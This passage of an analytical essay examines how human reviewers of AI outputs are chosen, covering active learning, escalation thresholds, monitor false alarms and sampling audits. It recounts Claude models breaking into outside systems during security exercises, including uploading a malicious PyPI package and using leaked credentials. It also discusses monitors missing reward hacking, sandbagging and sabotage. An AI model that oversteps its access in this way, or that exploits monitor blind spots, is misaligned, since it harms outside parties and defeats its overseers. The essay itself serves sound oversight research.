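The main selection rule, information gain, is the uncertainty of the models' combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. If two models both give the first clip a 50% chance of winning, both quantities are one bit, so the gain is zero. If one gives it 5% and the other 95%, the combined uncertainty is still one bit, but each model's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. Unlike entropy, information gain avoids using labels on comparisons that all the models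 rate near 50%, but both rules miss confident errors that the models share.

With simulated labels, active selection clearly improved learning for three of the five methods, most of all for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Zhou and Biyik's own method learned fastest on average, but it did about as well with random comparisons as with chosen ones. Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain didn't improve their method either.

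Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with comparisons from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the workers' preferences well. They think this is probably because the workers wanted different things, while the methods were built to learn one person's preferences. Tests with simulated raters can miss this problem, because those raters share a single goal even if they make random mistakes. Language-model developers also collect comparisons from many people who don't all agree.

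### Google's expert labels

Google has developed a way to use far fewer labels when training models to apply its content policies. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes how it works:

1. A language model labels a large pool of cases, having seen few or no examples.
2. Clustering finds places where cases with opposite labels overlap.
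3. Experts label close pairs of cases on which the model's labels conflict.
4. Google fine-tunes the model on the expert labels and repeats the process, tracking how often the model agrees with the experts beyond chance.

In experiments, Google replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert ones, a 220-fold to 400-fold reduction. Agreement between a 3.25-billion-parameter model and the experts then improved by 55–65%. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the largest reported for systems in production. Since Google changed both the raters and the cases, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from how the cases were selected.

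The experts see similar cases that the model labeled differently. If the model catches some examples of a coded insult and misses others, the experts will probably see close pairs of these examples, and may see far more of the insults than a random sample would contain. If the model labels every example acceptable and the insults resemble ordinary posts, no nearby labels conflict and the experts see none of the insults. If such insults make up one case in 1,000, a random sample of 450 cases would have a 36% chance of including at least one.

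Another Google project searches away from that boundary. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) look for advertisements that become offensive when shown for a particular search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. They start with advertisements that people have labelled offensive and find others through similarities in images and landing pages. This uncovered clusters of offensive content that random sampling had missed. Like other searches that start from known examples, it would be less useful for finding a new kind of offence.

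### Who does the comparing?

The way raters are chosen and their labels combined can hide a problem even when the raters see the right case. Google's advertising team tests raters on clear-cut cases, keeps labels only from those who score well and consistently, and resolves conflicting labels by majority vote. Screening and voting both reduce careless mistakes, but a majority vote can also discard a correct label when most raters are wrong.

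Suppose one rater in five would recognise a coded insult, and three raters chosen at random judge it. The chance that at least one recognises it is 49%, but the chance that at least two do is only 10%. A majority vote would therefore catch the insult less often than a single rater, who would recognise it 20% of the time. Sending every case with a dissenting label to an expert would preserve the 49% chance, but experts would have more cases to review. Kumar and colleagues do have experts check some likely labelling errors, including cases that a person called offensive but an early model confidently called inoffensive.

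Kumar and colleagues report that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is inoffensive. Raters may therefore miss some of the harmful cases in a random sample. A selection rule that gives them a more balanced mix could both show them more harmful cases and help them recognise those cases.

### Do these studies measure coverage of rare harm?

None of these studies measures what share of rare harmful behaviour reaches a rater. Most of the tests of selection don't involve human raters at all:

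| Study | Source of labels when testing selection | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | simulated | task score |
| *LEMUR* | simulated | task score |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | win rate, benchmark accuracy |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | benchmark scores |
| Zhou and Biyik | mostly simulated, one test with crowd workers | accuracy in predicting preferences |
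| Google's expert-label method | human experts | agreement with experts |

A harmlessness win rate can't substitute for a measure of coverage. If a model gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 10,000, correcting that reply changes the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. In Oh and colleagues' results, win rates varied by ten times that much even in the most consistent set of repeated runs.

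The AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, but it had no instruction to mark a response down for being dangerous. Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all the responses in advance so that they could compare the selection rules. If they had added a score for harm and had people check it, they could also have counted how many of the most harmful responses each rule selected and compared that with random selection.

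## What reaches people when an AI reviewer screens the outputs first?

When a system produces more outputs than people can read, its developer usually has a model read them first. This AI reviewer settles most cases and escalates the rest to a stronger model or a person. People then see only what the last automated stage passes on.

### Doubt or suspected harm

Let h be the AI reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is harmful. With two possible verdicts, its confidence in the likelier one is c = max(h, 1 − h). Developers mostly use one of two threshold rules:

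- Escalation on doubt passes a case on if c < τ.
- Escalation on suspected harm passes a case on if h ≥ t.

The table shows what happens with τ = 0.9 and t = 0.5.

| Estimated chance of harm | Escalation on doubt | Escalation on suspected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | machine lets it through | machine lets it through |
| 30% | person | machine lets it through |
| 60% | person | person |
| 97% | machine blocks it | person |

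If the AI reviewer escalates only the outputs it is unsure about, people don't see the ones that look most dangerous. That may be acceptable if the system blocks those outputs, but then nobody notices wrong blocks or learns that a new kind of attack has started. If the reviewer escalates only the outputs it considers likely to be harmful, people don't see those it gives a 30% chance of harm, and if its estimates are accurate, 30 of every 100 such outputs are harmful. A developer could cover both groups by escalating everything above 10%, but the queue would be longer. Under all of these rules, people don't see dangerous outputs that the reviewer puts at 2%, like the cleaning tip in the earlier example.

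Studies of content moderation and of AI judges mostly escalate on doubt. Monitors that watch AI agents mostly escalate on suspected harm.

### Learned escalation in content moderation

A model's own confidence is often a poor guide to its errors, so Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict a moderation model's errors. It estimates the chance that a moderation label is right from the label's probabilities, the moderation model's stated confidence, and whether that model reported inconclusive evidence or an unclear policy. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the label stands. Otherwise a person reviews the case. Asking the moderation model to reason before answering didn't help, because the model became more confident and its confidence became less accurate.

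Where to set τ depends on costs. If a missed error costs c_mis and a review costs c_rev, a review pays for itself when

(1 − s) × c_mis > c_rev.

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review (c_rev) at about 0.64 of the cost of an error (c_mis), which they estimated from the customers a business would lose. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the label is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. A single threshold therefore can't suit both a mislabeled joke and mislabeled instructions for a weapon. Bachar and colleagues name their use of fixed costs as a limitation of the study.

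The tests of the learned rule used English texts and short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the learned rule sent 148 of about 900 labels to people, while a rule based on the margin between the top two probabilities sent 331. The published scores imply that people would have seen about 70% of the moderator's 150 errors with the learned rule and slightly more with the margin rule, which required more than twice as many reviews.

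The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

c_mis × missed errors + (c_rev − c_mis) × caught errors + c_rev × needless reviews.

This formula credits each caught error twice, because it leaves out the error's cost and then also subtracts it. Under the formula, the learned rule cost $38, the margin rule $132, and never escalating $127. If each caught error is credited only once, the learned rule costs about $125, barely less than never escalating.

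Results on the videos were mixed, and in one case the cheaper rule would have shown people fewer errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the moderator, the learned rule reduced the reported cost from $51 to $40 and the number of reviews from 90 to 20. Each review was more likely to find an error, but only about 8 of the moderator's 45 errors would have reached a person, compared with somewhere between 24 and 30 under the margin rule.

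### Fast judges and strong judges

Developers also escalate cases from one AI judge to another, and no person makes the final judgment. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), the fast judges were decision models, which return a probability in a single pass without writing any text. They judged which of two responses was better, and the pairs with the least certain judgments went to Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers.

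On LLMBar, a test of how well judges recognise responses that follow instructions, the two fast judges used for routing were each right about 87% of the time on their own. Escalating 10% of pairs raised accuracy to 90.7%, and escalating 17% raised it to 91.7%, the same as using Opus for every pair. On JudgeBench, where judges more often have to check whether an answer is correct, accuracy was 91.5% with 41% of pairs escalated and 92.3% with 60% escalated, below the 94.4% Opus achieved alone.

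How much escalation helps depends on whether the fast judge is less confident when it is wrong. For the two judges used for routing, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 71–90% of the time, depending on the test. For a smaller decision model, Kev-4B, the range was 63–81%, so more of its escalations would go to pairs it had already judged correctly. Opus was the most accurate judge on most of the tests it took, but Subramanian found its stated probabilities the worst calibrated of the general-purpose language models in the comparison.

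An escalation rate of 17% is low if a second model reviews the escalated outputs, but far too high if people do. A service with a million outputs a day would need people to review 170,000 of them.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare escalating uncertain cases with escalating the same number at random. The reward model compared two responses and also produced a score, u, for how far the pair lay from the model's training data. If u exceeded a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decided instead. The researchers kept u separate from how closely matched the two responses were, because a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but can't settle a question on which people disagree.

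The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | All categories, by uncertainty | All categories, at random | Safety only, by uncertainty | Safety only, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
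| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Averaged across all categories, choosing by uncertainty was clearly better than choosing at random, but on the safety comparisons random choice did better at the two higher rates. The reward model was probably more uncertain about reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 90% to 97%, so its calls went there. The safety differences are small and may be partly chance. On a second, harder benchmark, choosing by uncertainty did better on safety too, by 1.1 percentage points at the highest rate. Still, an overseer who saw only the overall average would not know that the calls had done little for safety in the first test.

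Uncertain cases also take longer to review. DeepSeek-R1 took 3% to 70% longer on pairs chosen by uncertainty than on the same number of random pairs. If human reviewers slow down in the same way, they will get through fewer cases in a fixed number of hours when the queue consists of hard ones.

### What does *Trust or Escalate* guarantee?

A threshold tuned on past data comes with no promise about future cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that it does. The developer picks a permitted disagreement rate α, such as 10%, and a permitted chance of failure δ, such as 5%. People label a calibration sample. Starting with the strictest confidence threshold, the method calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people among the cases it would decide itself. It then relaxes the threshold until that limit would exceed α. With probability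 at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the final threshold λ satisfies

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

A cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, it abstains, and the developer can send the case to a person.

This improves on trusting a model's reported confidence, because the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor. Poor scores only reduce the number of cases the judges decide. But the guarantee applies to the average over all the cases they decide, so, as with the bounds on average error in active learning, every dangerous case could be among the permitted disagreements. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration sample.

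A developer could ask for the same guarantee on dangerous cases alone. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, that requires at least 29 labelled dangerous cases, even if the judge gets every one right, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If one decided case in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to label about 29,000 random decided cases to find 29 dangerous ones. No calibration sample can provide this guarantee for a danger that appears only after deployment. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so if people and the judge overlook the same danger, the case counts as a success.

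### False alarms use up the reviews

Even a good monitor that escalates outputs for suspected harm will raise mostly false alarms, because harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 outputs, 100 of which are harmful, and people can review 1,000. The detection and false-alarm rates below are made up, but those in the middle row are close to what good monitors achieve in tests.

| Threshold t | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Harmful outputs seen in 1,000 reviews |
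|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | about 16 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 19,980 | about 5 |

The last column assumes that people pick flagged outputs at random. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the monitor's misses from 50 to 5, but people then see 5 harmful outputs instead of 50, because the queue has grown to about 20 times their budget. All three settings still beat random review, which would show them one. If people start with the highest scores instead, lowering the threshold doesn't reduce the number of harmful outputs they see, but it doesn't increase it either once the queue exceeds their budget. The extra flags help only if another person or model can review them.

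The monitor in the middle row catches 80% of the harmful outputs and raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. In tests by METR (2025) on transcripts of AI agents, the best monitors caught 80–90% of misbehaviour at that false-alarm rate. The misbehaviour consisted of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. METR expected about 6% of the labels in part of the collection to be wrong, so some of the monitors' apparent mistakes may have been labelling errors.

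Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Trying to catch more cases meant having more false alarms to check. Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where catching nearly every instance is essential. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs at all, though Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this. A developer who relies on such a reviewer needs a rule for handling refusals, or those cases will get no verdict.

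In the middle row of the table, only 1.6% of the flags are real, or about one in 63. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) estimates that the share would be about as low in audits of AI research if 1% of the research were sabotaged. A person who has dismissed 62 false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is real.

In some cases, human reviewers at Anthropic have dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false positives, though the company doesn't say why. The monitors check the environments in which Claude models train for tasks that are broken or that reward cheating, and a person has to rule on each flag. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. During a month-long freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The wrongly dismissed flags left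 flawed environments in training longer than they should have been, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Changing the rule that selects what people review could not have caught these flaws, because they had already reached a person.

Adding stages can shorten the queue. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. Each layer can remove false alarms but also drop real cases. If harmful cases have to pass all four layers, and each layer passes on 90% of the harmful cases it receives, about 66% reach a person.

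An early screening stage that uses little compute can sharply reduce detection if nobody has tuned it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a gate that decides which of an agent's actions an AI auditor examines. Without the gate, the auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe ones. An untuned gate reduced the number of audits by only 19%, but detection fell to 37.0%, so the skipped audits must have included many that would have exposed unsafe runs. After a language model tuned the gate and the auditor's instructions together, the system detected 72.8% of unsafe runs with fewer than a third of the original audits, and false alarms fell to 5.9%. Most of the lost detection was therefore avoidable, but a developer who measured only the reduction in audits would not have noticed the loss.

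### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

A harmful case can fail to reach people because no reviewer, human or machine, looked at it, or because a reviewer looked and judged it harmless. Both happened with the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

All four incidents took place in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. The runs each lasted about 10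 to 34 hours, so even one transcript is a lot for a person to read.

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated review on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. In July, it had AI agents do its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, because it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. That search didn't include the transcript of the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a more accurate reviewer would not have caught it.

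Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about 770 working years to review them.

The search turned up only the four incidents already known. That is good evidence against a large number of similar ones, but each stage has limits. The initial scan looked for internet access, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of harm in the remaining 472 million transcripts. The second stage used Claude to judge Claude, and models tend to share errors. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

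Anthropic found the errors of judgement when it later tested its monitors on the incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that guard against dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. The monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where they accepted the model's talk of a simulation as true. The reviewer already had the transcript in that case, so a wider search would not have helped.

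It is unclear whether withholding an agent's reasoning from monitors would help. In METR's tests, access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident. A second reviewer that sees only the actions and their results might therefore catch some problems that one reading the reasoning would miss.

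METR ran into a similar problem when it investigated a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson recount that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR warned that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

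People can make this mistake too. When Anthropic first described three of the incidents, on July 30, it called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic then studied the reasoning more closely, reran the models with altered evidence, and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now thinks it should have been less confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's statements.

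## How can anyone estimate what was never reviewed?

A developer can't tell from the labels on selected cases how many errors remain among the cases nobody reviewed. Those labels can also give a badly wrong error rate for the whole pool. Suppose a content filter has passed 10,000 replies as acceptable, 1,000 with low confidence and 9,000 with high confidence. People review half of the low-confidence replies and find 100 bad ones. They also review 1% of the high-confidence replies, or 90, and find one bad one. Of the 590 replies reviewed, 101 are bad, so the raw error rate is 17%.

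That rate is far too high for the whole pool, because unsure replies make up 85% of the reviewed cases but only 10% of the pool. The developer could also make the opposite mistake by correcting the 101 bad replies and treating the job as done. The best estimate from these reviews is that about 200 other bad replies would still be in use.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the raw rate by counting each reviewed case 1/π times, where π is its inclusion probability. An unsure reply had a one in two chance of review, so each bad one counts as two. A confident reply had a one in 100 chance, so the single bad one counts as 100. The estimate is (100 × 2 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10,000, or 3%. In general, for a pool of N cases,

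estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed cases,

where yᵢ is one if case i is bad and zero if it isn't. The estimate is right on average because a bad case adds 1/π to the sum with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly one.

Any single estimate can still be far off. In this example, the one bad confident reply accounts for a third of the estimated total. If reviewers had found none, the estimate would have been 2%, and if they had found two, 4%. Even if 100 of the confident replies are bad, a 1% sample misses all of them about 37% of the time. With one bad reply found in 90 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the number of bad confident replies runs from about 3 to about 540.

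### Cases with no chance of review

Suppose the reviewers had looked only at unsure replies, so that weighting could not account for the confident ones. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, work out how large the resulting error is. On average, the estimate falls short by

(1/N) Σ Lᵢ, summed over the cases with no chance of selection,

where Lᵢ is the model's loss on case i, here one for an error and zero otherwise. The shortfall is therefore exactly the errors in the excluded group, and measuring it would require reviewing that group. In the example, the estimate would average 2% whether none of the 9,000 confident replies were bad or all of them were.

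*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from inside the selected set cannot support any useful upper limit on what the selection missed. More unlabelled data or a cleverer formula would not help, because two pools can have identical labels inside the set even if one has no bad cases outside it and the other has only bad cases there. Reviewers who stay inside the set could not tell the two pools apart.

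The remedy is to give every case some chance of review. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making most selections by the usual rule and a small share at random. If 59 of the 590 reviews in the example were picked at random from the whole pool, every reply would have at least about a 0.6% chance of review. An error found at that probability would count as about 170 errors, so the estimate would be noisy, but it would no longer leave out the confident replies.

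### Training on weighted labels

Weights can also correct what a model learns from selected cases. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, process a stream of cases like this:

1. For each new case, compute a probability p of asking for its label, based on the case and the labels so far.
2. Ask with probability p.
3. If a person labels the case, add it to the training set with weight 1/p.
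4. Choose the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss.

If p, the probability of requesting a label, never falls below some fixed minimum, the learner eventually finds the best hypothesis in its class, whatever the data look like. The uncertainty rule in Dasgupta's four-group example has no such guarantee, because it never selects group B for labeling. With a minimum of 10%, people would label about a tenth of group B, each label would count as up to ten, and the threshold would move to the correct place. In the worst case, the bound allows for 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, where p is the minimum. For a minimum of 10%, that is 200 times as many.

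On 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on every label, but used fewer than a third of them. A simpler version trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then set p according to how much the trees' predictions differed, with a minimum of 10%. Using 65.6% of the labels, it performed at least as well as ordinary learning.

The main version sets p to roughly the largest difference in loss between any two remaining hypotheses. If they all agree about a case, p is zero. As with DHM, this doesn't harm the choice between hypotheses, but estimates of how often the chosen hypothesis is wrong will miss any error they all make. An overseer therefore needs a minimum p above zero, even when the learner doesn't.

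Farquhar and colleagues adapted the weights to the more common situation in which an algorithm picks cases one by one from a fixed pool, without picking any twice. For the m-th of M picks from a pool of N, made with probability q, the weight is

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If every remaining case was equally likely to be picked, the weight v is one. For the first of 100 picks from a pool of 10,000, v is about 0.11 if the case was ten times as likely as average to be picked, and about 9.9 if it was a tenth as likely.

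These weights removed the bias from estimates of a fixed model's loss, which were otherwise too high because active learning picks hard cases. When used in training, the weights improved linear regression, but neural networks trained on weighted labels did about the same as those trained on unweighted ones or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, which makes its loss look too low. This partly offsets the upward bias from selecting hard cases, and weighting removes only the upward bias.

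A developer could reasonably train on unweighted labels and still use weights to estimate the error rate, as long as the labels used for the estimate were not used in training. Few researchers seem to have considered the issue. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks and found that two mentioned the bias and none dealt with it.

### Reviews that find errors and reviews that measure them

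The best way to divide a budget depends on whether people want to catch bad cases or to estimate how many there are. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose cases for the second purpose. Their estimate starts from the model's own labels and corrects them with weighted human ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ], summed over the whole pool.

Here fᵢ is the model's label, yᵢ is the human label, and ξᵢ is one if a person reviewed the case and zero otherwise. The filter in the example labelled every reply acceptable, so f is zero throughout and the estimate is 3%, as before. The part of the variance that depends on the selection rule is proportional to the average of

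(y − f)²(1/π − 1).

An error with review probability π = 1/2 adds 1 to this quantity before averaging, and an error with π = 1/100 adds 99. Confident errors that people rarely review therefore cause most of the variance. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of case.

Applied to the example, with 200 bad replies among the unsure ones and 100 among the confident ones, the formula gives these results for three ways of spending 590 reviews:

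| Rule | Unsure replies reviewed | Confident replies reviewed | Bad replies seen | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 500 | 90 | 101 | 1.0 percentage points |
| Random review | 59 | 531 | 18 | 0.7 percentage points |
| Best for estimating | 189 | 401 | 42 | 0.5 percentage points |

Reviewers see by far the most bad replies under the original split, but it gives the least precise estimate of the error rate, less precise even than plain random review. A developer who wants both many bad replies found and a precise estimate has to divide the budget between the two goals. Finding many errors is not evidence that the estimate of the remaining ones is good.

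The best split also requires knowing the error rates in advance. Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty as a guess, which fails when the model is confidently wrong. They therefore mix in a share τ of uniform random selection, with a default of one half when the model updates as labels arrive. Every case then has at least τ times the chance of review it would have under purely random selection, so at that default even the most confident error keeps at least half that chance.

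Selecting cases this way saved labels on real data. To estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, the method needed over 85% fewer survey answers than a plain random sample for the same precision. Most of that saving came from using the model's predictions, because the method needed only about 25% fewer answers than random selection combined with the same predictions. For a question about age and income in census data, the method saved about 80% of labels compared with a plain random sample and more than 60% compared with random selection combined with predictions.

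Selecting by uncertainty can also give less precise estimates than selecting at random. This happened in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025), which repeated the election exercise with a model that was trained on little data and had poor uncertainty scores. The paper's remedy is to mix random and uncertainty-based selection, choosing the mixture from an estimate of how large the model's errors are and allowing for that estimate being wrong. In this test, the mixture gave more precise estimates than either method alone. With enough data and good estimates of the model's errors, it is never worse than random selection.

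When errors are very rare, the usual confidence intervals can mislead even if the weights are correct. They rely on a central limit theorem, which requires that no single case contribute too much to the total. In the example, reviewers have a 37% chance of finding no bad confident reply. If they find none, the standard formula gives an error rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%, although the true rate is 3%. Exact bounds for each group avoid this false precision.

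### When a random audit finds nothing

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random reviews find no errors is (1 − p)^n. When a review finds none, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an exact upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) ran a small audit of this kind in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency in Clinical Trial Workflows*. They needed reference answers for hundreds of items in clinical-trial protocols. GPT-5 settled each answer from three candidate versions and gave a confidence score. Human experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest scores and confirmed 35. Two experts also reviewed 24 random answers from the rest and confirmed all of them. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that the answers were about as accurate as fully manual work by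 two independent annotators.

The 24 random reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7%, only slightly below the 12.5% that the experts found among the least confident answers. The true rate may well be much lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 random reviews that find no errors.

The number of reviews needed grows quickly as the number of errors to rule out shrinks. The table assumes one million unreviewed cases and an audit that finds no errors.

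| To show at 95% confidence that | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| fewer than 10,000 are bad | about 300 |
| fewer than 1,000 are bad | about 3,000 |
| fewer than 100 are bad | about 29,500 |
| fewer than 10 are bad | about 259,000 |
| none is bad | 950,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can avoid this growth. When the excluded group contains no missed cases, an audit still needs on the order of N₀/m labels from that group to rule out m missed cases among its N₀ members. This holds even if the audit adapts as it goes and people have already labelled everything in the selected set. A random audit is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible, unless the developer assumes something about where the bad cases are.

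Their guarantees also require the developer to commit to the selection rule and the audit plan before looking at the audit labels. A developer who finds errors and adjusts the rule to catch them needs to test the new rule on a new sample. Reporting the same audit as clean would mean testing the rule on cases used to build it.

An audit can also estimate how many errors a developer chooses to leave uncorrected. METR's collection of agent transcripts, MALT, contains 10,919 runs, of which people manually reviewed 2,690. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but, based on the runs it reviewed, expects 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be about 490 runs. The reviewed part of the collection contains only 171 runs in which an agent showed one of the listed behaviours without being prompted to. METR excluded the unreviewed runs when it measured its monitors' accuracy, so these errors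 did not affect those results.

The 6% estimate is reliable only if the reviewed runs resemble the unread ones. METR found its examples through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, among other methods, and warns that the label frequencies don't show how common the behaviours are. Reviewing a random sample of 500 unread runs would estimate the error rate among all of them to within about two percentage points. Publishing the expected rate is still much more useful than just calling the unread runs benign, because other researchers can take the rate into account.

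### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have long faced this problem in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the other side's requests. Software ranks the documents, and people read from the top until relevant ones become scarce. They can then sample the unread documents to estimate the share that are relevant, which is called elusion. Samples of 2,399 documents became common in the field because, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains, a sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence.

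A low elusion rate can still leave many relevant documents unread. In a dispute involving the company Deal Genius, which the law firm Sidley summarised, a sample of almost 2,400 documents from the unread pile contained two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The whole pile held about 660,000 documents, so the court's special master calculated that about 530 relevant ones would remain in it, and concluded that the parties needed to consider further searches. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the exact 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to about 2,000.

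Elusion alone is also a poor measure of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the review may still have missed half of the relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of claims made for such software, argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. This is because only the relevant documents in a sample provide information about recall. If 1% of documents are relevant, a random sample of 2,400 contains about 24 of them, and an estimated recall of 75% then has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

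A larger elusion sample still wouldn't find relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents and a sample from each of three groups:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
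| Read and marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last row and treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives a recall of 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The review missed 380,000 relevant documents, and reviewers had already seen nearly four in five of them.

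Real reviews can show a gap similar to the one in this exaggerated example. An ACEDS article describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100% because the sample of discarded documents contained nothing relevant. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, estimated recall at 64%. Courts in two large American cases, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. The article's author has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he isn't neutral, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

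The same design would suit the oversight of AI systems. Human reviewers at Anthropic have wrongly dismissed correct flags. To catch such errors, an audit would have to sample dismissed flags as well as unflagged transcripts. The auditors shouldn't know which group a case came from, because they may expect to find nothing if they know that every case has already been cleared.

### Cancers found between screenings

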